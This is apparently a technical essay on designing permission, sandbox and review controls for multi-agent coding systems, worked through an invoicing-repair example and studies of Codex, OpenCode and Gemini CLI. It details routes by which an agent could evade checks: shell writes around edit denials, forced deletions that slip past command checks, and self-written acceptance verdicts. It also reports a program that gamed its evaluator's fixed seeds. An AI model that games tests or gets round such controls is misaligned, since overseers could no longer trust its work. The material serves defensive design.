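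The sandbox blocked writes outside the workspace on every volume, but it blocked deletions only on the volume that held the workspace. This contradicts an assumption in Jing's model that a control that blocks writing to a file also blocks deleting it. In the invoice repair, deleting the test for 31 January could be as useful to the executor as changing it, at least if the test program doesn't report missing tests. A sandbox check should therefore include attempts to delete and rename a protected file as well as edit it.

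The sandbox also caused all six of the final variant's refusals of legitimate tasks. The gate permitted work in the temporary folder, but the sandbox permitted writing only in the session's working directory. Jing first counted 11 refusals, but five were reading tasks that the model of the sandbox had misclassified as writing. The corrected refusal rate is 11.1%, with a 95% interval of 5.2% to 22.2%. Generating both lists of permitted locations from one source would probably remove most of these refusals without making the system less safe.

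Jing alone wrote the system and the benchmark, and ran everything on one Windows machine. The benchmark stayed fixed, but Jing repaired the system after the benchmark exposed faults, so the final version had an advantage it wouldn't have against new attacks. Most results record whether the system permitted an action, not whether damage followed. The study also leaves out collusion between agents, such as an executor persuading another agent to change the test, which separate roles are meant to prevent.

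Even with these limits, the study gives good reason to put a sandbox behind any rule that inspects commands. The effect had the same direction in every comparison, and the compiler study offers an independent explanation for it. The exact percentages shouldn't guide the design of other systems.

### A separate account or machine

Even without a sandbox, the operating system can block the executor from changing the acceptance tests if the executor runs under its own account and that account has no right to change them. The block covers shell commands and the harness's file tools, tool servers and hooks, provided that the whole harness runs under that account. On Linux and macOS, the right to delete or replace a file normally comes from its folder, so the account must also lack write access to the folder.

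This arrangement can also separate the executor from the checker, which a shared sandbox can't do. The checker's account can write reports, the executor's can write source code, and the operating system can tell which agent made each request.

Containers and virtual machines put a boundary around the whole environment. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes virtual machines as the strongest separation because each has its own kernel, the core of the operating system. But the boundary protects only what lies outside it. If a container has write access to the project folder, the executor can still change everything in that folder. In the compiler study, the container blocked none of the fifteen routes because the protected files were in the project folder it shared with the host. The acceptance tests should be left out of the executor's container or made read-only there.

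Running the executor on a separate machine does not protect the tests if the executor has a token that can write to the main repository. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and gives the session only limited credentials.

The compiler study suggests a broker for work that needs protected files. A second account owns the files, and the agent sends it a request that names only a version of the agent's code. The second account runs a build recipe that the agent can't edit and returns a filtered reply. The filter is the hard part of preventing the agent from reading the files. Compiler error messages reveal lines from them, but a reply of only "pass" or "fail" makes repairs much harder.

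A broker suits the acceptance tests better. If the only aim is to stop the executor from changing the tests, the broker's reply can include the full error message. If the tests should also stay hidden, the problem of filtering the reply returns. Either way, the acceptance run executes the executor's code under the second account, so it needs a fresh copy of the tests that this code can't alter. Someone also has to maintain the recipe, which the executor could have adjusted itself without a broker.

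An administrator can switch off this separation, and so can an agent whose account can obtain administrator rights. Developers often have those rights on their own machines. Claude Code also doesn't require a container. Anthropic calls a shared container configuration a convention, and recommends device management or software allowlists for organisations that need to prevent developers from running the agent outside it.

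For the invoicing project, it seems reasonable to use an Edit deny rule and a strict sandbox while the executor works, and to run the deciding tests afterward under another account. The rule and sandbox stop accidental changes early, and the executor can see why they were blocked. The second account protects the result of the merge if the executor gets past both.

### Fixed rules and model judgement

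Some harnesses use a language model as a request check. A model can compare an action with the user's request and catch changes the user didn't ask for, which no path rule can define. It can also recognise a known danger in a new form. Jing's string gate missed 51 of 117 attacks, many of them ordinary dangerous commands with unusual spelling, and Jing points out that a model may understand such variants where fixed rules fail.

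Model-based checks can also fail safely. Li and colleagues tested the checks in Claude Code and Codex with malformed, empty or missing replies from the underlying model. Both harnesses blocked the action in all ten tests, though only after one to three minutes of retries. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, Codex's check approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it.

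The argument against relying on these checks is that an instruction planted in the text they read might persuade them as well as the executor. Both checks receive text that the agent wrote, and the Codex check also receives tool output and the agent's justification. Li and colleagues didn't try to construct such an instruction, so their result identifies a possible attack but doesn't measure how often it would succeed. Jing's models also changed their answers between identical runs, which makes it hard to verify that a model-based check will refuse a particular action.

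A fixed rule applies regardless of what an agent argues. Guidance reported by Help Net Security calls default deny at each tool call the most important pattern for securing agents, and says that "the model is never the control". This is expert advice that no measurements support, and a fixed rule that inspects only the text of a command is still weak. But the advice fits the acceptance tests well, because checking whether a file is in a certain folder needs no judgement.

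A model's judgement is more useful for actions that the matrix generally permits. For example, the executor may edit any source file, and a model could detect that the executor has started rewriting the payroll code during an invoice repair. Jing suggests combining the two kinds of check, with fixed rules taking precedence on whatever they can express, but hasn't tested the combination. The model could then refuse an action that the rules permit but, under the checking order Joshi recommends, could never approve one that they forbid.

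## Keeping the checker's verdict independent of the executor

A checker with its own account and its own row in the matrix can still end up giving the verdict that suits the executor. In the invoice repair, this could happen in four ways:

- The executor changes the acceptance test for 31 January.
- The executor reads the test and writes code that is right only for the dates in it.
- The executor changes the branch after the checker has accepted it.
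- The executor writes "accepted" in the record that the merge program reads.

Permissions and careful record-keeping can prevent all four, but they can't stop a model acting as the checker from making the same mistakes as the executor.

### Tests the executor can't change

In the invoicing matrix, the merge program rejects any branch that changes the tests. Ignoring everything in the branch except the source code is simpler. Ai and colleagues did this when EvoTrias worked on the OR-Tools library. Each candidate was a patch, a list of changes, that could touch only four named source files. The evaluator applied the patch to a fresh copy of the library, so a change to the build settings or the scoring code would not have reached the evaluation. The evaluator then built and ran the solver, and a script computed the score from the solver's logs.

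For the invoice repair, the test program could copy the executor's source folder into a fresh checkout of the main version, which has the original tests. It should also run the invoicing program as a separate process and read the date from the printed invoice. If the test program loads the executor's code into its own process, that code can interfere with the running test.

### Hiding the test cases but not the rules

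Ai and colleagues also measured what happens when agents can read the scoring code. They again used the signal-processing task, this time to test EvoTrias and two versions of CORAL, a system whose coding agents direct their own search. One version has a single agent and the other has four. Each system ran three times with the evaluator's source code exposed and three times with it protected.

The original evaluator uses five fixed signals. Ai and colleagues then scored the finished programs on 25 new signals of the same five kinds and on 20 signals that included new kinds of signal and noise.

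| System | Evaluator | Original signals | New signals, same kinds | New kinds of signal and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

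Exposure raised the original score by 0.093 on average, but it raised the score on new kinds of signal by only 0.009. The gain was smaller on new kinds of signal in all three systems. Four-agent CORAL and EvoTrias scored 0.020 lower on these with exposure, although a difference that small could be chance with three runs per setting.

One-agent CORAL still gained 0.066 there. Besides the fixed test signals, the source code contains the evaluator's task definition and scoring method, which can help improve a program on any signal. One-agent CORAL had the lowest protected score, so it may have had the most to gain from this information. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no run revealed the scoring code without the test signals.

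One program that one-agent CORAL wrote with the evaluator exposed shows both effects. It sorts each signal into one of the five original kinds and applies a filter tuned for that kind. According to a comment in the code, the filters were tuned against the evaluator's fixed seeds, the numbers that generate its test signals. The program also sets its last output value so that the score's lag term is always zero. It scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the new kinds.

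The exposed runs let agents read the evaluator, and their prompts pointed to its source. EvoTrias's prompts also encouraged agents to read it. An executor that has access without such prompting might exploit the evaluator less.

The remedy is to give the executor the rules without showing it the test cases. EvoTrias gives agents the objective, the constraints and the meaning of each measure, but keeps its evaluator private. In the invoice repair, the executor's instructions should explain how to calculate a due date when the next month is shorter, but should not list the dates the acceptance tests use. Repeated scores still reveal a little about the hidden cases, but this leak did no visible harm in the protected runs, where no system scored much lower on new signals than on the original ones.

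Hiding test cases from the executor has no benefit when the test covers the whole task. In circle packing, the evaluator scores the one arrangement the user wants, and exposing the test to the executor changed the score by less than 1%.

### Approvals that cover exact bytes and work once

If the checker's acceptance of the repair names only the branch, the executor can add anything to the branch before the merge program acts. The acceptance should therefore include a hash, a short value computed from the bytes of the work. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly change the work without changing its hash.

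Jing's policy gate records a file's hash when it approves the file. The gate and the program that runs the file both recompute the hash before execution. Adding the check in the program that runs the file raised the share of post-approval changes blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, or from 19 to 28 of the 31 cases in that part of the benchmark. Jing also tried seven kinds of change on a working system with a decoy file. Two of them deleted the decoy before the check was added, and none of the seven ran afterwards.

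A separate weakness is that an agent can reuse an approval if it stays valid after the first use. The share of reuse attempts blocked rose from 77.8% to 100% after approvals were made single-use. The program that carries out the action records the use itself, because a separate reporting step could fail unnoticed and leave the approval valid. Reuse was hard to detect because each instance looked like an ordinary approval in the log, and only a test that deliberately reused an approval exposed the problem.

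Git identifies every commit by a hash, so the checker can record the hash of the commit it accepted in its verdict. It should also record which versions of the main branch and the tests it used, because a repair that passed yesterday may fail after someone else's merge. Each acceptance should be valid for only one merge. Otherwise, if a person later finds a fault and undoes the merge, the supervisor could use the old acceptance to merge the same faulty repair again.

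### Separating writing from running in L3M

A build turns text that an agent wrote into code that a machine runs. L3M, Amazon's agent runtime, separates writing from running so that no party does both with the same bytes. In the simplest version, an agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but only a human can approve it, using a command that agents can't run. The approval stores a hash of the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls. If any of these change, L3M refuses to run the Makefile until a human approves it again. The model also can't add arguments to the run.

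This suits the program that runs the acceptance tests, because its commands should rarely change even though the code under test changes constantly. It would be tiresome for a build script that agents edit every hour.

Eisenach and colleagues also describe a staged build that two agents share:

| Stage | Agent | What it can read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch packages | builder | public lists of required packages | yes |
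| Build | builder | source code, read-only | no |
| Run | runner | finished program, read-only | no |

The parent agent passes the finished program to the runner by its hash. If a planted instruction hijacks the builder, the builder can produce a harmful program but isn't permitted to run it. If one hijacks the runner, the runner can't alter the program and can write only to a fresh output folder. No stage that has seen private source code regains network access, so the build can't send that code out.

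This protection doesn't cover the build stage, which needs its own sandbox because compiling can run code through build recipes and compiler plugins. L3M provides the components for the two-agent split but doesn't require it. If the parent passes programs to the runner without checking them, the runner will run harmful ones too.

In the invoice repair, as in Trellis, only the run that decides the merge needs such strict separation.

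### A record the executor can't write

Hashes don't help if the executor can write to the record of verdicts, because it can enter an acceptance with the hash of its own work. The harness should therefore write the record. In L3M, the harness fills in the sender, time and identifier of every message between agents, and the model supplies only the content. Each message must fit on one line, so an agent can't write text that looks like a second message from someone else. Similarly, only a hook can write to EvoTrias's task list, and it records events such as an agent starting or stopping, not what agents report about themselves.

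Jing keeps the gate, its policy and its log where the agent can't write. But the log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once: 9.66% with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were also incomplete. The main benchmark handled one action at a time and had every step recorded, so it didn't reveal the problem.

A missing log entry can change a decision. If the entry showing that someone has used an approval is missing, the approval may work again. If the entry for a rejection is missing, an earlier acceptance may become the latest verdict on the branch.

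Jing fixed the losses with three changes. A lock lets only one process write at a time, each record goes out in a single write, and the program waits until the operating system has committed the record to disk. Tests with one, two, four and eight writers, each repeated five times, then lost no records. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which hardly matters for a merge that happens a few times a day. A separate check has to count damaged lines, because the program that reads the log skips them without warning.

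Long logs can slow approvals. At 50,000 lines, finding a newly issued approval took 164 milliseconds, and reading the log from the end cut this to under one millisecond. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce a log that long within a month or two.

### Agents that approve each other's requests

A rule against self-approval usually blocks a request if the requester and the approver have the same name. Two agents can satisfy this rule by approving each other's requests, even if neither intends to cheat. Each might be inclined to help, or both might have read the same planted instruction. Jing cites an industry warning about this weakness but didn't test it.

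The remedy is to make approval run in one direction, which a designer can check by drawing an arrow from each role to whoever approves its requests. If the arrows form a loop, the roles in it can together approve their own work. In the invoicing matrix, the executor's arrow points to the checker and the supervisor's points to the merge program. There is no loop, because the checker has no changes of its own for the executor to approve.

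Loops form easily when a team uses fewer agents by having executors review one another. Three executors that all submit changes and review each other's work have the same rights, whatever their titles. If the team wants this arrangement, the harness should choose the reviewer for each change and never assign two agents to review each other. A test program or a person still has to make the final decision, because three hijacked executors could approve any change.

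L3M uses a reviewer model with no tools, so the reviewer makes no tool calls that would themselves need approval. It reads a risky tool call and the agent's reason for it, then labels the call safe or "wild". The agent can defend a call labelled wild, and if the two still disagree, L3M asks a human. If nobody answers, L3M refuses the call by default. It also treats a reviewer's reply without a verdict as wild.

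A call that the reviewer labels safe runs without a human seeing it. The reviewer relies partly on a reason that the agent wrote, which may leave out where a value came from. By default the reviewer is a smaller model or, if none is configured, the agent's own model. Eisenach and colleagues call the review an extra layer of defence and rely on the grants as the actual boundary.

### A checker built on the executor's model

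If the executor misunderstands what a due date means at the end of a month, a checker that uses the same model may make the same mistake. The most direct evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested six models on questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than wrong answers from other models. This held after allowing for how lenient each model was as a checker and how readily checkers accepted each model's errors. The size of the effect may differ for code, but a shared misunderstanding could plausibly cause it there too.

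Using another company's model as the checker helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models from different companies. So the strongest models, which a team would most like to use as checkers, tend to share more errors.

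Kim and colleagues also had some of the models judge the others. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own provider.

Several judges don't remove the problem either. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

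judges whose errors are unrelated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206 were worth 3.51.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also compared judges built on the same Qwen model that differed only in their random training seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the formula, two of these near-identical judges are equivalent to about 1.45 independent judges, and two different models to about 1.6. Using a different model therefore helps, but the pair still falls far short of two independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026)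 found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, which are a different kind of automated judge.

These studies mostly concern answers to short questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to a checker's work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Claude and three models from other developers then reviewed the items in fresh sessions.

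One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The two models' reviews were still not fully independent. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, so independent reviews with those detection rates would have found about 96 in total.

The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. The mixed pair did only 4.1 percentage points better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, a difference that isn't statistically significant. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than Claude. On code, Claude's reviews scored highest, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2% for the next best model. F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one. On tutorials, all the other models did better than Claude.

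Song's result is only suggestive. The records of Claude's reviews don't include its raw output, and the number of errors it found ranged from 29 to 56 between runs. The 56.7% figure came from one of the better combinations of runs. Because Claude planted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how well it finds its own accidental mistakes, which is where a shared blind spot would matter most.

*Pramana* (2026) rejects any use of model reviewers as a safety gate. It argues that measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct answers, which tests provide only partly, and that a stronger judge would need the same checking. This is a good reason not to let a model's acceptance replace a test or a person's approval. Model reviewers can still be useful, since even Song's weaker pair found more than 40% of errors.

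I think the checker for the invoice repair can run on the same model as the executor if the merge also requires passing acceptance tests and a person's approval. The checker should work in a fresh session, because in Song's experiment a second review in the same session scored significantly worse than a review in a new one. It should see the user's request and the branch but not the executor's assessment, because reviewers in an earlier pilot by Song agreed with previous conclusions when they could see them. If the team has the budget for a second model review, a capable model from another developer is probably the better choice, but the team shouldn't count two acceptances as two independent votes.

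## What partial enforcement leaves open

Blocking one way to reach a result has no effect if the same participants can reach it another way. Suppose the invoicing team stops the executor's edit tool from writing to the reports folder but leaves the executor a shell that can write there. The executor can still record its own work as accepted without anyone's help.

To know what a control achieves, a designer has to consider every route to the result the control is meant to prevent. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a measurement and applies it to Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI.

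### Counting who has to take part

The measurement starts from a list of outcomes. Each outcome is a result, such as the deletion of a certain file, with fixed starting conditions and a completion test. Outcomes don't specify a tool, so the same list works for agents with different tools. The tests are strict, so replacing a credential, for example, counts only if the new one works and the old one has stopped working.

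The next step is to find which groups of participants could bring about each outcome. A participant is a person or a model whose action or fresh approval the outcome requires. Programs that apply fixed rules don't count, and neither does a parent agent that only started the agent doing the work.

A group is sufficient for an outcome if its members can bring it about without anyone else. It is a *minimal sufficient coalition* if it stops being sufficient when any member leaves. If an agent can delete a file by itself, the agent alone is a minimal sufficient coalition. The agent and the user together form one only if every way the agent could delete the file needs the user's approval, so a harness that only sometimes prompts the user is not enough.

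Agents come and go during a session, so Chen and colleagues collect the minimal coalitions from every state that a configuration allows. Let X be the list of outcomes, R the outcomes that at least one coalition can reach, and n(x) the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x. Two numbers then summarise the configuration:

v = |R| / |X|

m = (sum of n(x) over all x in R) / |R|

The first, system authority, is the share of outcomes on the list that the system can reach. The second is the average number of participants needed to reach each of those outcomes.

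### The invoicing project as an example

Six outcomes are enough for the invoicing project: a write to each of the five path classes, and the merge of a change to the program. The example includes only agents and assumes that the merge program acts as soon as it finds an acceptance, so the supervisor doesn't have to request the merge.

Now suppose the project has two faults: the executor's shell is unconfined and runs under an account that can write all five classes, and the merge program accepts any verdict it finds in a file in the reports folder.

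| Outcome | Who can do it, as designed | Who can do it, with both faults |
|---|---|---|
| Write plan | supervisor | supervisor or executor |
| Write source | executor | executor |
| Write tests | nobody | executor |
| Write reports | checker | checker or executor |
| Write rules | nobody | executor |
| Merge a change | executor and checker together | executor |

As designed, the agents can reach four of the six outcomes, so v = 4/6, or about 0.67. Three of those need one agent each and the merge needs two, so m = (1 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.25. With both faults, the executor can reach every outcome alone, so v and m are both 1, even though the permission matrix hasn't changed and the edit tool may still refuse every path outside source.

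The team could respond in several ways:

| Change to the faulty project | v | m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Bar the edit tool from tests, reports and rules | 1 | 1 |
| Keep verdicts in a record that the executor's account can't write | 1 | 1.17 |
| Confine the executor's shell to source | 0.67 | 1.25 |

Barring the edit tool changes neither number, because agents can still edit the same files through the shell. If the record is protected, the merge requires the checker again, but the executor can still write to all five path classes by itself.

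Confining the shell restores both original values because only the checker can then write the file that the merge program still trusts. The team should still protect that file, since otherwise one gap in the sandbox would let the executor merge its own work again.

The project with a protected record also shows a weakness in counting how many agents a merge needs. The executor can still write rules, including the checker's definition, so it could tell the checker to accept everything. The merge would still count as needing two agents, even though one controls the other.

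*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar method that handles this case better. It counts trust domains, which are groups of components under common control. A second component adds no separation if one party can change its rules, supply all the inputs it accepts, switch it off or bypass it. By this test, the executor and the checker it has rewritten count as one trust domain.

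Wu and colleagues also treat updates, recovery and replacing credentials as possible routes to an action. In their model of a protocol from Havenlon, their own company, the ordinary route needs five trust domains, while a route that replaces a certificate needs three. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its results don't establish how secure any deployed system is. The invoicing project has a similar route, since anyone who can reset the merge program's account can also merge.

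### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues compiled 599 outcomes, ranging from reading a credentials file to deploying software, and examined 13 configurations. They studied the source code of one fixed version of each product and ran operations in controlled environments with made-up data. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest group that could complete it. If a route needed an approval, they supplied it.

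| Configuration | One participant | Two | Three | Out of reach | v | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask; Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build; OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
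| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

Full Access mode in Codex mostly removes a check. In Ask mode the user provides that check, and in Auto mode a reviewing model called the Guardian does. Full Access lets the main agent complete 279 outcomes without this second participant, and the share of the list that it can complete alone rises from 53% to 100%. The mode adds only two outcomes to the list, both of which change the identity or password of an account through a session that is already running.

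In OpenCode's Plan mode, the main agent can't use the built-in edit tool on ordinary project files. Yet Plan reaches the same 537 outcomes as Build, each with a single agent. The main agent still has a shell, which OpenCode doesn't sandbox, and it can start a child agent with Build's editing rights. Someone who chooses Plan to prevent changes is relying largely on the model to follow instructions.

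Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Most of the remaining 76 are reads through built-in tools. Chen and colleagues found that general command execution was the most important source of authority in all three products, because one shell gives access to compilers, databases, network programs and much else. An agent with a short tool list can therefore still have very broad authority.

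Gemini's Plan mode also shows why v and m have to be read together. Plan makes most of the outcomes that needed the user's approval unreachable, so they no longer count towards the average. This is why its m is only 1.09, compared with 1.86 for Default, and the lower figure doesn't indicate weaker control.

Unlike removing the shell, adding model review to Gemini CLI leaves every mode able to reach the same outcomes as before, but nearly all of them need one more participant. A reviewing model called Conseca has to approve each action that reaches it, in addition to any approval the user already had to give. The exceptions are 11 outcomes that finish while the harness is still validating the request, before Conseca sees it.

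### How a refused deletion can still succeed

Chen and colleagues studied eight forced deletions of files or folders in detail, five inside the project and three outside it. The table compares the result of an agent's ordinary deletion request with what the agent can achieve by any permitted route.

| Deletion | Codex Ask | Codex Full Access | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the project, ordinary request | agent and user | refused | agent alone |
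| Inside the project, any route | agent alone | agent alone | agent alone |
| Outside the project, ordinary request | agent and user | refused | agent and user |
| Outside the project, any route | agent and user | agent alone | agent alone |

Codex has a request check that recognises forced deletions. In Ask mode it sends them to the user, and in Full Access it rejects them. But it examines a command only when the command starts, so it misses later input to a shell that is already running. It also misses some deletions that don't name the program in the usual way. An agent in Full Access can therefore carry out a deletion that the check has just rejected.

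In Ask mode, the same two gaps let the agent delete files inside the project without involving the user. Outside the project, the sandbox blocks the deletion however the request is written. The results were the same in Auto mode, where the Guardian takes the user's place.

OpenCode checks for paths outside the project, but this too depends on recognising the command. It has no sandbox to block a command that the check misses, so that command can run without the user's approval. Chen and colleagues found this gap in 12 outcomes on the list, including copying, moving and reading files outside the project.

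Bypassing a request check therefore removes a participant only if no resource boundary still blocks the action. This agrees with Jing's benchmark, in which a sandbox stopped most of the attacks that a policy layer had let through. Anthropic likewise warns that a shell command approved in Claude Code's Manual mode can write anywhere the user's account can.

Some approval prompts depend on details that don't affect the result. For example, the usual way of building a Python package may write to a cache outside the project, which triggers a review in Codex, but a build that avoids the cache produces the package without a review. For eight outcomes on the list, the usual method needed approval in Codex, but the agent could also achieve the outcome without approval. A task may therefore not require approval even if a team sees a prompt every time an agent performs it.

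These cases also show that some improvements take more work than others. To make an outcome impossible, a designer has to close every route to it. To make it require two participants, the designer has to close every route that one participant can complete alone or extend it to need a second. Limiting a single agent takes less work, because other agents can keep their routes.

The most useful change for the invoicing team is to replace an open shell with a confined one, because this closes many routes at once. Programs that the development environment starts outside the shell's sandbox can leave other routes open. NVIDIA therefore recommends sandboxing the whole environment, including hooks, tool calls and the scripts that start tool servers, and running these under their own user account where possible.

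### Adding agents without adding checks

Adding an agent creates a check only under *authority separation*, where an existing agent can't succeed until the new one takes part. The alternative is *authority replication*, where the new agent can do alone what an existing agent could already do alone.

To distinguish them, Chen and colleagues give each participant a score. Let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome x that includes participant p. The score is

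a(p) = (1 / |X|) × (sum of 1 / d(p, x) over all x in X),

where an outcome that p can't help to bring about adds nothing. For one outcome, the possibilities look like this:

| Arrangement | Agent A | Second agent | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts alone | 1 | – | 1 |
| A or B can act | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A acts, R must approve | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The scores don't have to add up to 1, because a second agent with the same power leaves the first agent's power intact.

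In Codex's Ask mode, the main agent can complete 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so it scores (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764. The user scores 0.233. An agent that the main agent starts inherits the same permissions and also scores 0.764. Starting more such agents does not change how many participants each outcome needs.

OpenCode's exploration agent is a more surprising case of replication because its definition appears to make it read-only. Its job is to look through code, and it has no built-in edit tool, but it keeps an open shell. It scores 0.896, the same as the main agent, and can complete all 537 reachable outcomes alone.

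OpenCode asks the user before the main agent's file tool reads an `.env` file, which often contains passwords, but the exploration agent's file tool can read it without asking. This breaks the rule of attenuation because the exploration agent has a right that the main agent lacks. The main agent can get around this check by starting an exploration agent.

Gemini CLI's helpers vary much more. Its general-purpose helper matches the main agent in every mode that includes a shell. The code investigator has only reading and searching tools, and scores 0.115 without model review. The help agent can read the product's documentation and scores zero. These differences come from the tools and routes each helper has, which its title does not reliably indicate.

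Separation lowers the score of the agent that needs approval. In Gemini's Yolo mode, model review cuts the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer 0.450. In the invoicing project as designed, the executor and the checker each score 0.25. With both faults, the executor scores 1, meaning it could do everything alone, and the checker falls to 0.17 because merging no longer requires the checker. Adding three more executors of the same kind would give the team four agents that each score 1.

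A reviewer can also gain authority of its own. Codex's Guardian has a read-only profile and a shell for inspecting the work it reviews. Chen and colleagues found that it could still produce 134 outcomes alone. Of these, 104 were reads, but another 27 changed something, usually the state of a running shell or terminal. In one case, the Guardian could undo uncommitted changes in a database through an already open connection. Two more outcomes required the Guardian to start with administrator rights.

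The read-only profile protects files, but these changes didn't require writing to a protected file, so a checker with a read-only shell may still be able to affect the work it judges. The checker in the invoicing project should start without open database connections or sessions from the executor. A reviewer with no tools, like the one in L3M, avoids this problem but can't run tests or inspect the branch itself.

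### What the counts leave out

The numbers measure what a configuration lets an agent do, not how often the agent would do it. A careful model might never use a route that counts fully towards the score. All 599 outcomes have equal weight, so changing the colour of a terminal counts as much as deploying software. In the invoicing example, writing the plan counts as much as merging. A bad merge could do far more damage, so a team could give merging more weight.

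The measure does not account for how good a reviewer is. Codex's Ask and Auto modes have identical values of v and m, although a person reviews in one and a model in the other. Chen and colleagues note that people accept most permission prompts, so a required approval may prevent very little. Model reviewers can also fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that researchers at the AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that instructions planted in a code library could lead the automatic reviews in Claude Code and Codex to treat a harmful script as safe.

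The measure also doesn't count checks by ordinary programs. If the invoicing team replaced the checking agent with a test program, the merge would need only one agent and m would fall from 1.25 to its minimum of 1. A well-protected test program could still be a better safeguard, because the executor can't persuade it to accept a wrong date, so raising m isn't by itself a good reason to add model reviewers.

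The coalition count can obscure one agent's influence over another. Starting an agent counts as preparation, so an executor that starts and instructs its own checker still counts as needing a second participant. The reach calculation from the section on spawn rights handles this better because it assumes that a child does whatever its parent asks. A designer can use reach to find what an agent could obtain by directing others, and the coalition count to find routes the agent could take alone.

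~~~
Finding                           Effect of a route the study missed
Outcome out of reach              It may be reachable, so v may be too low
Outcome needs two participants    It may need only one
Agent's score                     It may be too high or too low
~~~

The possible errors matter because one successful operation proves that a route works, but proving that no other route exists is much harder. To show that an outcome needs two participants, Chen and colleagues had to rule out every way for one participant to reach it alone, which they did by arguing from the source code. The actual systems may therefore be less well separated than the table suggests.

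The results apply to particular versions and settings. Chen and colleagues obtained the source code in August 2026, and all three products change often. They tested Gemini CLI without a sandbox, custom rules or hooks, so a team that uses any of these could get different results. They didn't test Claude Code. The numbers are therefore a poor basis for choosing between products today, but the effects of an open shell and a late check don't depend on the version.

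### Vendor responses and related failures

On 25 September 2026, Chen and colleagues privately reported the gaps in command checking to OpenAI and OpenCode. They note that this disclosure doesn't mean either has confirmed the findings. As of late October, neither appears to have published a reply or announced a fix.

The gaps may have been fixed without an announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed a different serious flaw on 28 September without issuing a security advisory. A team therefore has to check whether the gaps remain in the version it uses.

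OpenCode's maintainers might also consider the behaviour outside what its permissions are meant to guarantee. A copy of its security policy, OpenCode's *Security*, describes permission prompts as a way to keep users aware of an agent's actions, says they are "not designed to provide security isolation", and recommends a container for users who need it. The warning is reasonable, but the mode names don't convey it, and a user who sees a refusal could easily mistake it for a firm limit.

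Other reports from 2026 describe similar gaps, in which a rule did not control what happened later. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reports that Gemini CLI, in one mode, ignored an operator's list of permitted commands when it ran commands. Google fixed the fault in version 0.39.1. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that in Codex workflows whose stages shared a workspace, a later stage could trust material left there by an earlier one. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes folder limits that covered a web page but not a background script started by that page.

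Elad Meged of Novee Security, who found the first two of these problems, advises teams to trace everything an agent can influence to any later stage that has different privileges. In the invoicing project, the obvious place to start is the merge program, which reads a branch, a verdict and its own settings. The team needs to know every account and program that can change any of these.

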